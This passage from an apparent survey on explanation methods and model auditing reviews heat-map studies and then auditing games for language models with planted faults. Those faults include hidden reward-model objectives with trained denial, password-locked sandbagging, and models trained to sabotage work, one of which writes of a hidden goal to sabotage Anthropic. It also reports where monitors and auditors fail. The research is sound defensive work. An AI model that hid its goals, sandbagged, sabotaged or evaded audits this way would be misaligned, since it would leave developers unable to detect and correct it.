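Participants clearly rejected the models with mislabelled training data or reset weights, and the model that was given breeds it had not learned. They did so mostly because the labels were wrong, and rarely because of the heat maps. They were less sure about the model that relied on the background as a shortcut. With two of the attribution methods, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the sound model. With Integrated Gradients, both models had a median rating of 3.

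Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's heat maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They may not have known whether the model or the map was at fault. The study compared three attribution methods with one another but did not include a condition with predictions alone, so it cannot show how much the maps contributed. The researchers caution that people might rely less on the labels in a task they know nothing about. Someone who can recognise a beagle can check a dog classifier's answers, but most people could not check a classifier's answers about X-rays.

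Idahl and colleagues argue that explanations should be most useful when a model relies on a shortcut, because its answers are then right for the wrong reasons. The study's most favourable result was that the heat maps showed the shortcut, but people did not reliably use what they saw to reach a decision.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the bird and dog experiment, anyone who knew about the backgrounds could check whether the heat maps highlighted them. Investigators often don't suspect a particular feature. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag in the image, but nobody has told her about the tag.

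If she suspected it, she could test the idea directly by pasting the tag onto other X-rays and seeing whether the diagnosis changed. The researchers used this test to confirm that their planted shortcuts had worked. For a cue c that went with class j in the training data, they calculated

score = P( f(x with c added) = j | f(x) ≠ j ),

the share of pictures that switch to class j when someone adds the cue. They counted a model as defective if the score was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1. An engineer who can run this test has little need of a heat map. An explanation would help her most by suggesting the tag in the first place, which is why the condition in which nobody suspects the shortcut matters most for diagnosis.

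In one study, researchers planted three cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. When a picture contained the tag or the stripes, attribution methods usually highlighted them. The methods did much worse with blur, which has no outline to highlight.

A highlighted tag was also weak evidence of a fault, because heat maps from sound models highlighted it too. The researchers compared the simplest attribution method's maps of the dog photographs with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The defective model's maps scored 0.71, and the sound model's scored 0.76. An engineer who trusted these maps could spend weeks removing a shortcut that the model had never used.

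An engineer has even less evidence to work with if none of the pictures she examines contains the tag. The researchers compared maps from sound and defective models on untagged pictures, reasoning that a method would not alert anyone if the maps looked alike. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is only weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, so these figures support the argument less well than the researchers suggest. But an engineer normally has no sound copy of her model for comparison, and an unusual map of an untagged knee would not lead her to think of a tag.

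The study also covered two methods that do not use heat maps. TCAV measures how much a concept, such as stripes, affects a model's output, using examples that the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. It was also less prone to false alarms, but it missed the blur. TCAV can only test concepts that the user thinks of. Influence functions, which rank the training pictures by their effect on a particular output, also helped only when someone already knew which pictures to inspect.

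Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. This time they included a group that saw only predictions. The table gives the median rating on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
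|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that only TCAV was effective, and only when people had been warned. The ratings are slightly more favourable to the other methods. People who had no warning but saw heat maps or concept scores rated the defective model 3, one point below the sound one, while those who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. The explanations therefore seem to have raised some doubt. However, 3 is the middle of the scale, and a tester who has only a vague doubt about a model cannot tell its developer what is wrong with it.

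### Evidence that people cannot see

People might miss a shortcut because the explanations contain no trace of it, or because they cannot recognise the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the person with software. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 small image classifiers that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They trained a detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60.

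On pictures of simple shapes, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. It beat chance even on pictures that did not contain the cue and came from classes the cue did not affect. The explanations therefore contained evidence of the shortcut, but Cardozo and colleagues found that it was often in a form people could not perceive.

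This result is encouraging for automated diagnosis, but the detector was trained on labelled explanations of many models with the same cue. An engineer facing an unknown shortcut has one model and no labelled examples of its fault.

An operator also has to choose which explanations to read. Idahl and colleagues criticise experimenters for showing participants only cases that contain the fault, which assumes that someone has already found those cases. To illustrate the problem, they removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of training data. The resulting model was right on only 47.5% of the test reviews containing the word, no better than chance, but those reviews made up less than 3.3% of the test set.

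Even at 3.3%, someone choosing reviews at random would need to read the explanations for 90 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing the word in at least one, and a single highlighted "movie" might not seem odd to her. Experiments that show people only the faulty cases therefore probably overestimate how useful explanations would be at work.

### Faults in tables of data

Explanations have helped people find faults in models that use tables of data. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which Kaur and colleagues (2020) gave data scientists two tools for exploring a model that predicted people's incomes. One was SHAP. The other was a generalised additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each feature to produce its output, so a user can plot each contribution on its own chart.

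Kaur and colleagues planted two faults in the data. For 10% of the people earning more than $50,000, they replaced the person's age with the average age, 38, as poorly designed software might do with missing values. They also included features that carried the same information, which can make each look less important than it is. Of 11 expert users, 4 mentioned the missing values and 3 mentioned the duplicated information. The study had no group without explanations, so some of those who found a fault might have found it without them.

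Chen and colleagues studied the missing values again with 80 online workers, in four groups of 20. The workers had to say whether a model's training data contained this fault. They practised on 15 cases with feedback and then judged another 15. The researchers also trained software to answer the same question from the same information.

| Information provided | Software accuracy | Human accuracy |
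|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

People with SHAP or the additive model did significantly better than those with LIME or predictions alone. SHAP users were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 40% for people who saw only predictions. That 27-point gap probably overstates the benefit of SHAP, because guessing at random would have been right 50% of the time.

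The amount of information mattered as much as the method. The software was right 63% of the time with the SHAP scores for one person, 84% with the scores for ten people, and almost 100% with the scores for a hundred. The human participants saw charts that combined 1,000 people. A fault in the training data affects the whole model, but one person's explanation may contain no sign of it. An unusual cluster at age 38 may stand out on a chart of many people's ages.

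No method was best for every question. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked users whether raising one feature would raise the model's output. LIME users were right 69.4% of the time and SHAP users 41.4%, although SHAP users had done better on missing values. A developer therefore needs some idea of the kind of fault she is looking for before she can choose a tool. The online workers also knew what to look for, because their practice cases had taught them to recognise this particular fault, and so did the people whom Adebayo and colleagues had warned about shortcuts. The results are therefore little evidence of how well people find faults that nobody has described to them.

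### A procedure for reviewing an agent

Giving people a method for using explanations may help as much as improving the explanations. The US Army has long used after-action reviews, in which soldiers discuss what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what happened, why, and what to learn from it. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) adapted this procedure for people assessing an AI agent.

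Their agent played a version of StarCraft II in which two sides send troops along two lanes to destroy each other's bases. Before each move, it predicted how the game would develop after various actions and estimated its chance of winning. The explanation displayed part of this search as a tree, with the predicted positions and chances beside each action. The researchers chose ten faults that had arisen naturally in the agent's predictions and exaggerated those that were too subtle to notice. In one, the agent predicted that the enemy would gain two units from a building that could produce only one. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99% if it bought one marine but 0.1% if it bought two.

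The 65 participants had experience with strategy games but no training in AI. Everyone predicted the agent's next move, watched what it did, and then searched the explanation for problems. The 33 people in the review group also wrote down why they thought the agent had acted as it did and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another and could label each problem.

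People who followed the review procedure found 23% of the faults on average, compared with 8% for those who did not. They submitted about twice as many reports (13.2 against 6.3), and 18% of their reports were correct, compared with 12%, which suggests they were not just guessing more. The difference in correct reports was only just significant (p = 0.046). Khanna and colleagues state that the review made people almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the average share of faults found was about three times as high.

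Both groups saw the same explanations, so this gain came from the procedure. The experiment can't show which part of the procedure helped, because the review group answered more questions, worked in a fixed order, had labels and spent significantly longer on the task. Participants whose labels referred to AI concepts, arithmetic or the rules of the game tended to find more faults, but people who are better at finding faults may also write better labels.

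The explanations were still necessary, because the faults were in predictions that only the tree displayed. The tree closely resembled the record of intermediate steps that Porter and colleagues wanted systems to keep, and participants could check it against rules they knew. One noticed that the troop numbers did not add up, and another that a damaged base had suddenly recovered. A heat map of a single large network is harder to check in this way. Even with these advantages, people who followed the review procedure missed three quarters of the faults in a two-hour session, and a developer would have had to check five or six of their reports to find one real fault.

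### Explanations that no person reads

Software can use an explanation without anyone having to interpret it. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *XMutant*, used feature attribution to decide how to alter test inputs so that a system would fail. (The first author is not the Chen who worked on the missing values.)

The XMutant tool starts with an input that the system handles correctly. For a handwritten digit, it describes the outline as a set of points, calculates a heat map, and picks a point near the area that most affects the output. It moves that point towards the centre of the area, redraws the digit and tests the system again. In film reviews, it replaces influential words with synonyms or adds synonyms beside them. For a driving system in a simulator, it looks for stretches of road where the heat maps change sharply from one camera frame to the next, and bends the road there.

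The researchers compared XMutant with DeepJanus, a test generator that chose its alterations at random in this experiment. The table shows the share of starting inputs that each tool had turned into failures. For each task, it includes one of the strongest versions of XMutant.

| Task | Rounds of alteration | With attributions | Random alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 40 | 57% | 18% |
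| Film reviews | 100 | 76% | 32% |
| Handwritten digits | 200 | 77% | 15% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 99% | 70% |
| Simulated driving | 10 | 87% | 51% |
| Simulated driving | 40 | 95% | 95% |

For driving, using attributions helped find failures sooner but did not find more overall. Finding them sooner is still useful because each attempt requires a simulated drive. The gains also varied between versions of the tool. On digits, a version that used the heat map to choose a point but moved it in a random direction had caused only 24% to fail after 200 rounds, so most of the benefit there came from knowing which way to move the point. On roads, the heat maps gave no consistent advantage in choosing the direction of the bend.

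On digits, calculating attributions with the best method nearly doubled the time per round, but XMutant was still 3.7 times as efficient as random alteration over the first 100 rounds. LIME was impractical because it took more than 200 times as long as random alteration.

Ten people examined a sample of the altered digits and recognised the original number in only about 70% of them, so the classifier may have been right to give a different answer for the rest. Excluding those cases would reduce XMutant's failure totals, but DeepJanus would still not be ahead, because people recognised even fewer of its digits.

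The XMutant results are some of the clearest evidence that explanation methods can help with test planning. The attributions did not have to be complete or easy to understand, because the software tested every suggestion by running the system. XMutant outperformed random search, but its advantage over other guided methods may be smaller. It also produces failures without describing what they have in common, so a tester still has to work that out before telling an operator which roads to avoid.

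### Grouping errors without explaining them

Slice discovery tools use a model's errors to look for groups of similar inputs on which it does badly. They do not show why the model failed on those inputs. A tester examines each group and tries to describe it, and her description could serve as the kind of warning that Cabrera and colleagues gave end users.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson and colleagues studied how people interpret groups of pictures on which a model does badly. They found that a description could fit most of the pictures in a group even though the model did not do badly on all pictures of that kind. Different users also formed different hypotheses about the same group.

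Suppose a tool groups 20 photographs in which a classifier missed a bicycle, and 16 of them show snow. One tester writes "fails in snow", while another notices that most of the photographs were taken at dusk. Both descriptions fit, but neither tester knows how many snowy or dark photographs the classifier got right. They could check both descriptions by testing the classifier on new photographs of bicycles in snow at midday and on dry roads at dusk. Johnson and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to give testers a wider range of possible errors to consider.

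Grouping tools are better than single heat maps for finding a system's limits because they start with many failures instead of one output. However, they depend on recorded model errors. If every test picture of a bird also shows the sky, a classifier that relies on the sky will make few mistakes, and the tool will have almost nothing to group. A heat map could still highlight the sky in a picture that the classifier got right.

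Idahl and colleagues see promise in combining the two approaches by grouping the explanations themselves. The reviews in which "movie" had a large influence might then form a group, which an investigator could find without reading 90 randomly chosen explanations. Idahl and colleagues did not test this with people. Investigators would still have to work out what each group meant and check their interpretation on new cases.

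## Investigations of language models with planted faults

The faults that researchers planted in classifiers mostly involved reliance on a single cue, such as a hospital tag. A language model's fault can be harder to describe. It may affect only the answers to one kind of user, or it may be a goal that influences many seemingly unrelated answers. Researchers run auditing games to test whether investigators can diagnose such faults. One team trains a fault into a model, often along with a tendency to deny it, and another team has to find the fault without being told what it is.

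The rules determine what the auditors can try. With black-box access, they can only send the model text and read its replies. White-box access also lets them record or alter the model's internal activations. Some games let them search the training data or train the model further, as a developer could.

### One cause behind many habits

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these games in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their planted fault exploited a common training method. Developers first train a reward model on people's ratings to score answers, then train the language model to give answers that score well. Reward models make systematic errors, so a language model can learn to give high-scoring answers that people do not like.

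Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the faulty model. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses with chocolate in recipes, film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then rewarded it for exploiting all but five of these biases, and finally trained it to conceal what it was doing. The rebuilt model also exploited the five omitted biases, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it was rewarded for.

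This made the game a test of diagnosis. An auditor who notices chocolate in an unlikely recipe has found a symptom, which a developer could train away without removing the cause. An auditor who knows that the model is trying to get high scores from a reward model can predict that it will also urge people to vote when they asked about something else.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Abhay Sheshadri led both this study and the replication. Later work on the same fault gives some idea of what each tool contributed.

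Conversation alone revealed little. When Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model interrogate their replica, the replica almost never disclosed its objective after the concealment training, even if the interrogator already knew it. Marks and colleagues had more success when their model wrote something other than the assistant's replies. When it wrote the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the reward model's biases. When it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing sample, an auditor would need about 250 samples with the first technique or 25 with the second. Neither technique worked on the replica, so whether they work depends on details of the concealment training that an auditor would not know.

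Sparse autoencoders let the auditors examine the model's internal activations. At each word or piece of a word, these activations form a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers label each feature by examining the text that activates it most.

Sheshadri and colleagues looked at the 20 features most active at the start of the replica's replies. One of them also became active on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was quoting a country's population, recommending a film or encouraging people to vote. A diagnosis needs this kind of evidence because it connects habits that look unrelated. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have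 helped a team that did not. In the original model, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its label might have been no use to an auditor. Marks and colleagues' auditors had an easier task in one respect, because their autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* identifies semantic search of the training data, which finds documents by meaning instead of exact wording, as one of the keys to winning this game, along with tools for examining the model's internals. An auditor puzzled by the chocolate could search for it and find a document that attributes it to the reward model. But the document is there only because the researchers planted the fault by writing about it. The training data behind an ordinary fault will seldom describe it.

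### Automated auditors

A person can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for large experiments. Anthropic therefore built agents, language models that can use tools and decide what to do next. One agent investigated Marks and colleagues' model by talking to it, searching its training data and examining its activations. Working alone, it found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and it often focused too narrowly on an early hypothesis. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

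Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model. A second agent exposed 7 of 10 planted behaviours in other models by holding hundreds of probing conversations. It produced many possibly worrying transcripts, which a person then had to read.

AuditBench is a broader test with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, one model praises everything Anthropic's researchers show it but treats other people normally. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to disclose the behaviour. Both methods rewarded answers that concealed it, and the stronger one also penalised answers that revealed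 it.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run it could chat with the target model and use at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it submitted ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every combination of target model and tool.

Three of the tools change how the auditor gets text from the target. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's reply. User sampling has the target write the user's message, a technique Marks and colleagues also used. Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, with no conversation. In the more elaborate versions of these tools, another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the auditor receives all the results.

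| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester with ready-made scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which alters activations to encourage honest answers | 22.3% |

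None of the white-box tools did as well as the three tools with generated prompts. Five white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations with the same concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, auditors with white-box tools did three or four percentage points worse than those with chat alone.

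The auditor wrote the same amount with every tool, but the tools did not use equal computing, because a second model wrote the generated prompts and its work did not count towards the limit. This may not matter much to someone choosing a tool, as prompts take little computing to produce. But the success of the tools that supplied generated prompts shows the benefit of asking many varied questions as well as of black-box access.

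The results also depended partly on how the researchers had planted the faults. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their faults from documents, probably because it prompts a model to continue a document. On models that had learned their faults from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, which could be chance. Nobody knows which group's faults a naturally occurring fault would most resemble.

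### Evidence that the auditor does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an auditor. They ran it on a faulty model and had a language model judge whether the tool's output contained information that would identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the auditor, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never tried it. When the auditor could write the opening of the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

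Other tools misled the auditors. Petri's ready-made scenarios mostly involve opportunities for sabotage. Auditors that read its summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them spent those questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they did not have, and the auditors followed these false leads.

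The auditor could also fail to draw a conclusion from good evidence. One model handled impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder gave the auditor a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was closely related to the fault. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for hard-coded answers. A judge who knows the fault will recognise that feature as a clue, but the auditor has to think of the fault first. People had much the same difficulty with the heat maps in Adebayo and colleagues' first experiment.

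Sparse autoencoders did help with a model that was biased against regulating AI. The auditor found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because seeing features related to government and regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy. Two of the tools with generated prompts did better still, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs. No white-box tool exposed the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. User sampling with generated prompts usually did, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor could compare the model's treatment of them with its treatment of other users.

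Claude Haiku 4.5 is less capable than the best models of 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may use the same tools better. That would narrow the gap between auditors with simple tools and those with elaborate ones, but it would not necessarily make internal methods better than questioning.

### Whether the secret is active when someone looks

A method that examines a model's internals can find only what the model is representing at that moment. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed coded instructions, and the third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman or, in another version, a man. A small language model then tried to guess the secret, with or without various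 tools.

White-box tools improved the guesses in most settings when the prompts were ordinary requests. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the models before the secret was planted. Those readings did not help, except with the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful signal therefore came from the planted secret rather than the auditor's general knowledge.

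When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling worked far better than white-box tools for two of the three secrets. Beginning the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" led to a correct guess more than 90% of the time for those two. White-box tools still improved on guesses made from the model's answers alone, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using the secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of it. An auditor who wants to use a sparse autoencoder should therefore examine the model while it is doing the suspicious task, not while it is answering questions about the task.

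The investigator also has to decide which of the many active features to read. Cywiński and colleagues scored each feature f by its average activation on the chosen words, multiplied by log(1/d), where d is how often the feature is active in text generally. If two features are equally active on the chosen words, one that is normally active on 1 token in 10,000 scores four times as high as one that is normally active on 1 in 10. This filters out features for punctuation and other common patterns, but it can also favour a rare feature unrelated to the fault.

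In an earlier version of the study, white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word because the researchers had trained that model on little else, which biased its activations towards the secret. They corrected this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Other researchers could easily make the same mistake and conclude that their tool works on faults in general.

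### When people investigate

Human auditors with plenty of time can do badly too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led by the UK's AI Security Institute looked for sandbagging, or scoring below one's real ability on a test, in five models. Two of the models sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were normal. One sandbagging model and one normal model also had odd habits designed to attract suspicion.

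The auditors had up to 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and labelling all three normal ones as sandbagging. This shows that their methods were unreliable against a team trying to defeat them, but not that the methods were worse than guessing, because coin tosses would do that badly about 19% of the time.

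One of the models that the auditors falsely accused was a copy of the weak model they were using for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. They expected it to be more capable, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. An automated transcript reader made a similar error about another normal model, treating its score of 49.9% as possible evidence that it was aiming for 50%.

The auditors had correct evidence from probes about the sandbagging model they missed. These probes were simple classifiers trained to separate honest from dishonest statements using a model's activations, and their scores for this model were high across many tasks. But the probes also reacted to harmless double negatives in other models, so the auditors could not tell which scores to believe and gave the correct ones little weight. Taylor and colleagues later concluded that checking which words triggered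 the probes might have justified more confidence, though probably not certainty.

In a second phase, the auditors could spend another 80 person-hours training the models. They trained a model on one correct answer to a test question and measured how much it improved on the whole test. The sandbagging model they had missed improved sharply on many tasks, so they identified it. But one normal model gained ten points, so they still suspected it. They also had no time to apply the method to the only task on which the other faulty model sandbagged. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

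This training removed the sandbagging in both faulty models, including on the task that the auditors had no time to try. A developer could therefore repair such a fault without diagnosing it, at least when she has correct answers to train on. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses a small amount of training to make hidden behaviours visible. The method needs only a small, fixed set of prompts and replies. These do not have to resemble the fault closely, and the auditor does not need to know what triggers the fault. The paper does not compare the method with other auditing methods.

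People did much better when the faulty models did not try to conceal their faults. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two normal versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were which then classified all five correctly within two hours.

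The automated auditor's reports and average scores revealed the sabotage in only one of the three models. The auditor had flagged sabotage in individual transcripts of the other two, but that evidence was lost when the software summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other bad behaviour. The researcher found the sabotage in those two models by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

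### What a model writes about its reasons

Some of the clearest evidence in those transcripts came from the reasoning that the models wrote before acting. One model, under pressure to release software without authorisation, wrote that "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic" and considered whether refusing might earn it more autonomy. It then refused, and someone who saw only the refusal would have had no reason to suspect the model.

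The researchers created the training examples by telling a model to sabotage its work and letting it reason about how to do so. They removed the instruction and the reasoning before training, but the goal of sabotage still appeared in what the trained models wrote. However, they had not trained the models to hide this goal. Training of that kind can change what a model writes about itself without removing the fault.

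Before the concealment training, for example, a user asked the replica of Marks and colleagues' model why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds. It correctly attributed the habit to a bias in its reward model. After the training, it answered the same question by saying that it found the format helpful. Both answers sound reasonable, and nothing in the second indicates that it leaves out the cause.

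A model may also fail to disclose its fault even without concealment training. In AuditBench, before any such training, models trained on documents describing their behaviour disclosed it in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on example conversations. This suggests that training on a description of a behaviour makes a model much more likely to disclose it, but training data does not usually include descriptions of unplanned faults.

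The same problem occurs with models that researchers have not made faulty on purpose. Cywiński and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and others, 2025). That paper documents models using information they were not supposed to have, such as leaked tests for a programming problem, without disclosing it. A developer who read only the written reasoning would think the model had solved the problem.

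In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that its new flagship model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

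Written reasoning is therefore most useful to investigators as a source of hypotheses, which they can test by changing the input. Reasoning that does not mention an influence is only weak evidence that the influence was absent, because the model might have left it out. Admissions also need checking, since models steered toward honesty have made false ones.

### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, because researchers usually plant them by briefly training a finished model on one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training leaves clear traces in the differences between a model's activations before and after it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think their own models may be unusually easy to audit. A fault that develops gradually during long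 and varied training might affect many more of a model's activations, each only slightly.

In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to defeat auditors, which would not usually happen with an accidental fault. They also trained the models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that had to plan its poor performance might reveal more in its written reasoning.

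The auditors also know more than an investigator normally would. AuditBench's auditor knows that each model has a behaviour to find, and it can make ten guesses. A developer examining a new model does not know whether it has one fault, several or none, and nobody can tell her whether she has found them all. The success rates in these games measure how often auditors find a particular fault, so they cannot give the probability that a model is sound after an audit finds nothing.

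Automated audits may also fail to recreate the conditions in which a fault occurs. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) scored how well Petri's transcripts could pass for real use. The average score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The extra realism did not significantly change how often the models cheated on their tasks, so the artificial conditions do not seem to have distorted this result much.

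Some AuditBench models also had a fault that nobody had planted. While checking their models, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for unintended behaviour. It found one problem that they could reproduce. In 2,240 transcripts, about a fifth of the total, the audited model continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. All but 5 of these transcripts came from models with the stronger concealment training.

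That pattern led the researchers to check the data for that method, where they found that an average of 11.2% of the training pairs contained a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. On a test of the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged for the problem fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few still flagged were false alarms.

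The researchers found the cause by comparing models that had the fault with models that did not and checking the data that only the faulty ones had used. They then confirmed the cause by removing it. They did not need to examine activations or get an explanation from the models. They were fortunate that the fault was visible in ordinary output and that they had trained comparable models by another method. A developer with a single model and a rarer fault would have neither advantage.

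## What testers, developers and users say they need, and what official guidance asks

Researchers running an experiment decide who gets an explanation and what task to use it for, but people at work can ignore the explanation, ask a colleague or try out the system themselves. Several research groups have therefore interviewed people about what they do and what they would like. The US Department of Defense has also issued guidance on how its testers should use explanation methods. Interviews and guidance are good evidence of what people expect from explanations, but weaker evidence of what explanations achieve.

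### Three tasks for a tester

In *How to Explain It to System Testers?*, Degen and Budnik (2024) asked 12 participants about an imaginary program that plans and runs tests of systems based on machine learning. The program would suggest a test strategy, choose test cases and determine the results. Participants discussed what a tester would need to know about each output, so the explanations were about the program's advice rather than the model under test.

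| Task | What the program would produce | What a tester would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Set a test strategy | Possible strategies, each with a ranked list of methods, a test architecture, a plan and a confidence level | What mainly drove the choice of strategy, the ranking and the architecture, and how the plan fits limits such as cost and equipment |
| Choose test cases | Test cases with their input data and metrics, and a test environment | Why these cases are suitable, which requirements they cover, whether they overlap, how long each takes and whether it is worth the time |
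| Judge the results | Results traced to requirements, a bug report, summary figures and responses to failed tests | How the test was configured, how its inputs are linked to the results, and how the results relate to monitoring of the model |

Suppose the program recommends testing a car's detection of road edges almost entirely in a simulator. The reason might be that a simulator can reproduce the riskiest conditions, or that nobody had listed a test track as available. A tester who knows the reason can tell whether to follow the advice or book the track.

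To choose test cases, testers need to estimate how useful each test would be. Suppose a test at another kerb takes 15 minutes and has a 1% chance of revealing a new fault, while a test at a level verge takes three hours and has a 20% chance. Kerb tests would reveal one fault every 25 hours on average and verge tests one every 15 hours, so the verge is the better use of time. But testers cannot estimate the 20% without some idea of which cues the car relies on. A good explanation of the test plan therefore depends on a decision model of the car, as Porter and colleagues would expect.

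The list for judging results contains little about diagnosis. The program would write a bug report and suggest responses to failures, but no item on the list covers explaining why the tested system failed. The closest item is the link between test inputs and results, which might show where the car failed but not why.

Degen and Budnik also examined whether established types of explanation met these needs. They proposed two additions, which suggests that the established types fell short there. The first is a "system domain", presumably for facts about the tested system, such as its requirements and architecture, which recur throughout their lists. Feature attribution omits such facts: a heat map can show that a network responded to a kerb, but not that the car also has to work on roads without one. The second is a hierarchical structure, which might let a tester start with the strategy and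 then move down to the methods and individual cases.

The explanations that different groups of users needed partly overlapped in content, so designers may not have to start afresh for every role. Degen and Budnik also suggest considering the inputs to a task when deciding what its explanation should include. For example, if a tester consults the list of known risks when she sets a strategy, an explanation of a suggested strategy should probably mention those risks.

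Finally, Degen and Budnik warn that their own method was risky because it used the same answers both to evaluate a draft and to work out what testers need. They showed participants a draft set of explanations and asked what was missing, unnecessary or in the wrong place. Someone shown a draft will probably suggest changes to it, and may never mention a need that the draft did not bring to mind.

### What developers use

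Developers describe more actual use of explainable AI (XAI). Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who knew about both AI and certification. The experts reported success in using XAI to find errors in existing models, check during development that a model's behaviour was plausible, and understand the data better.

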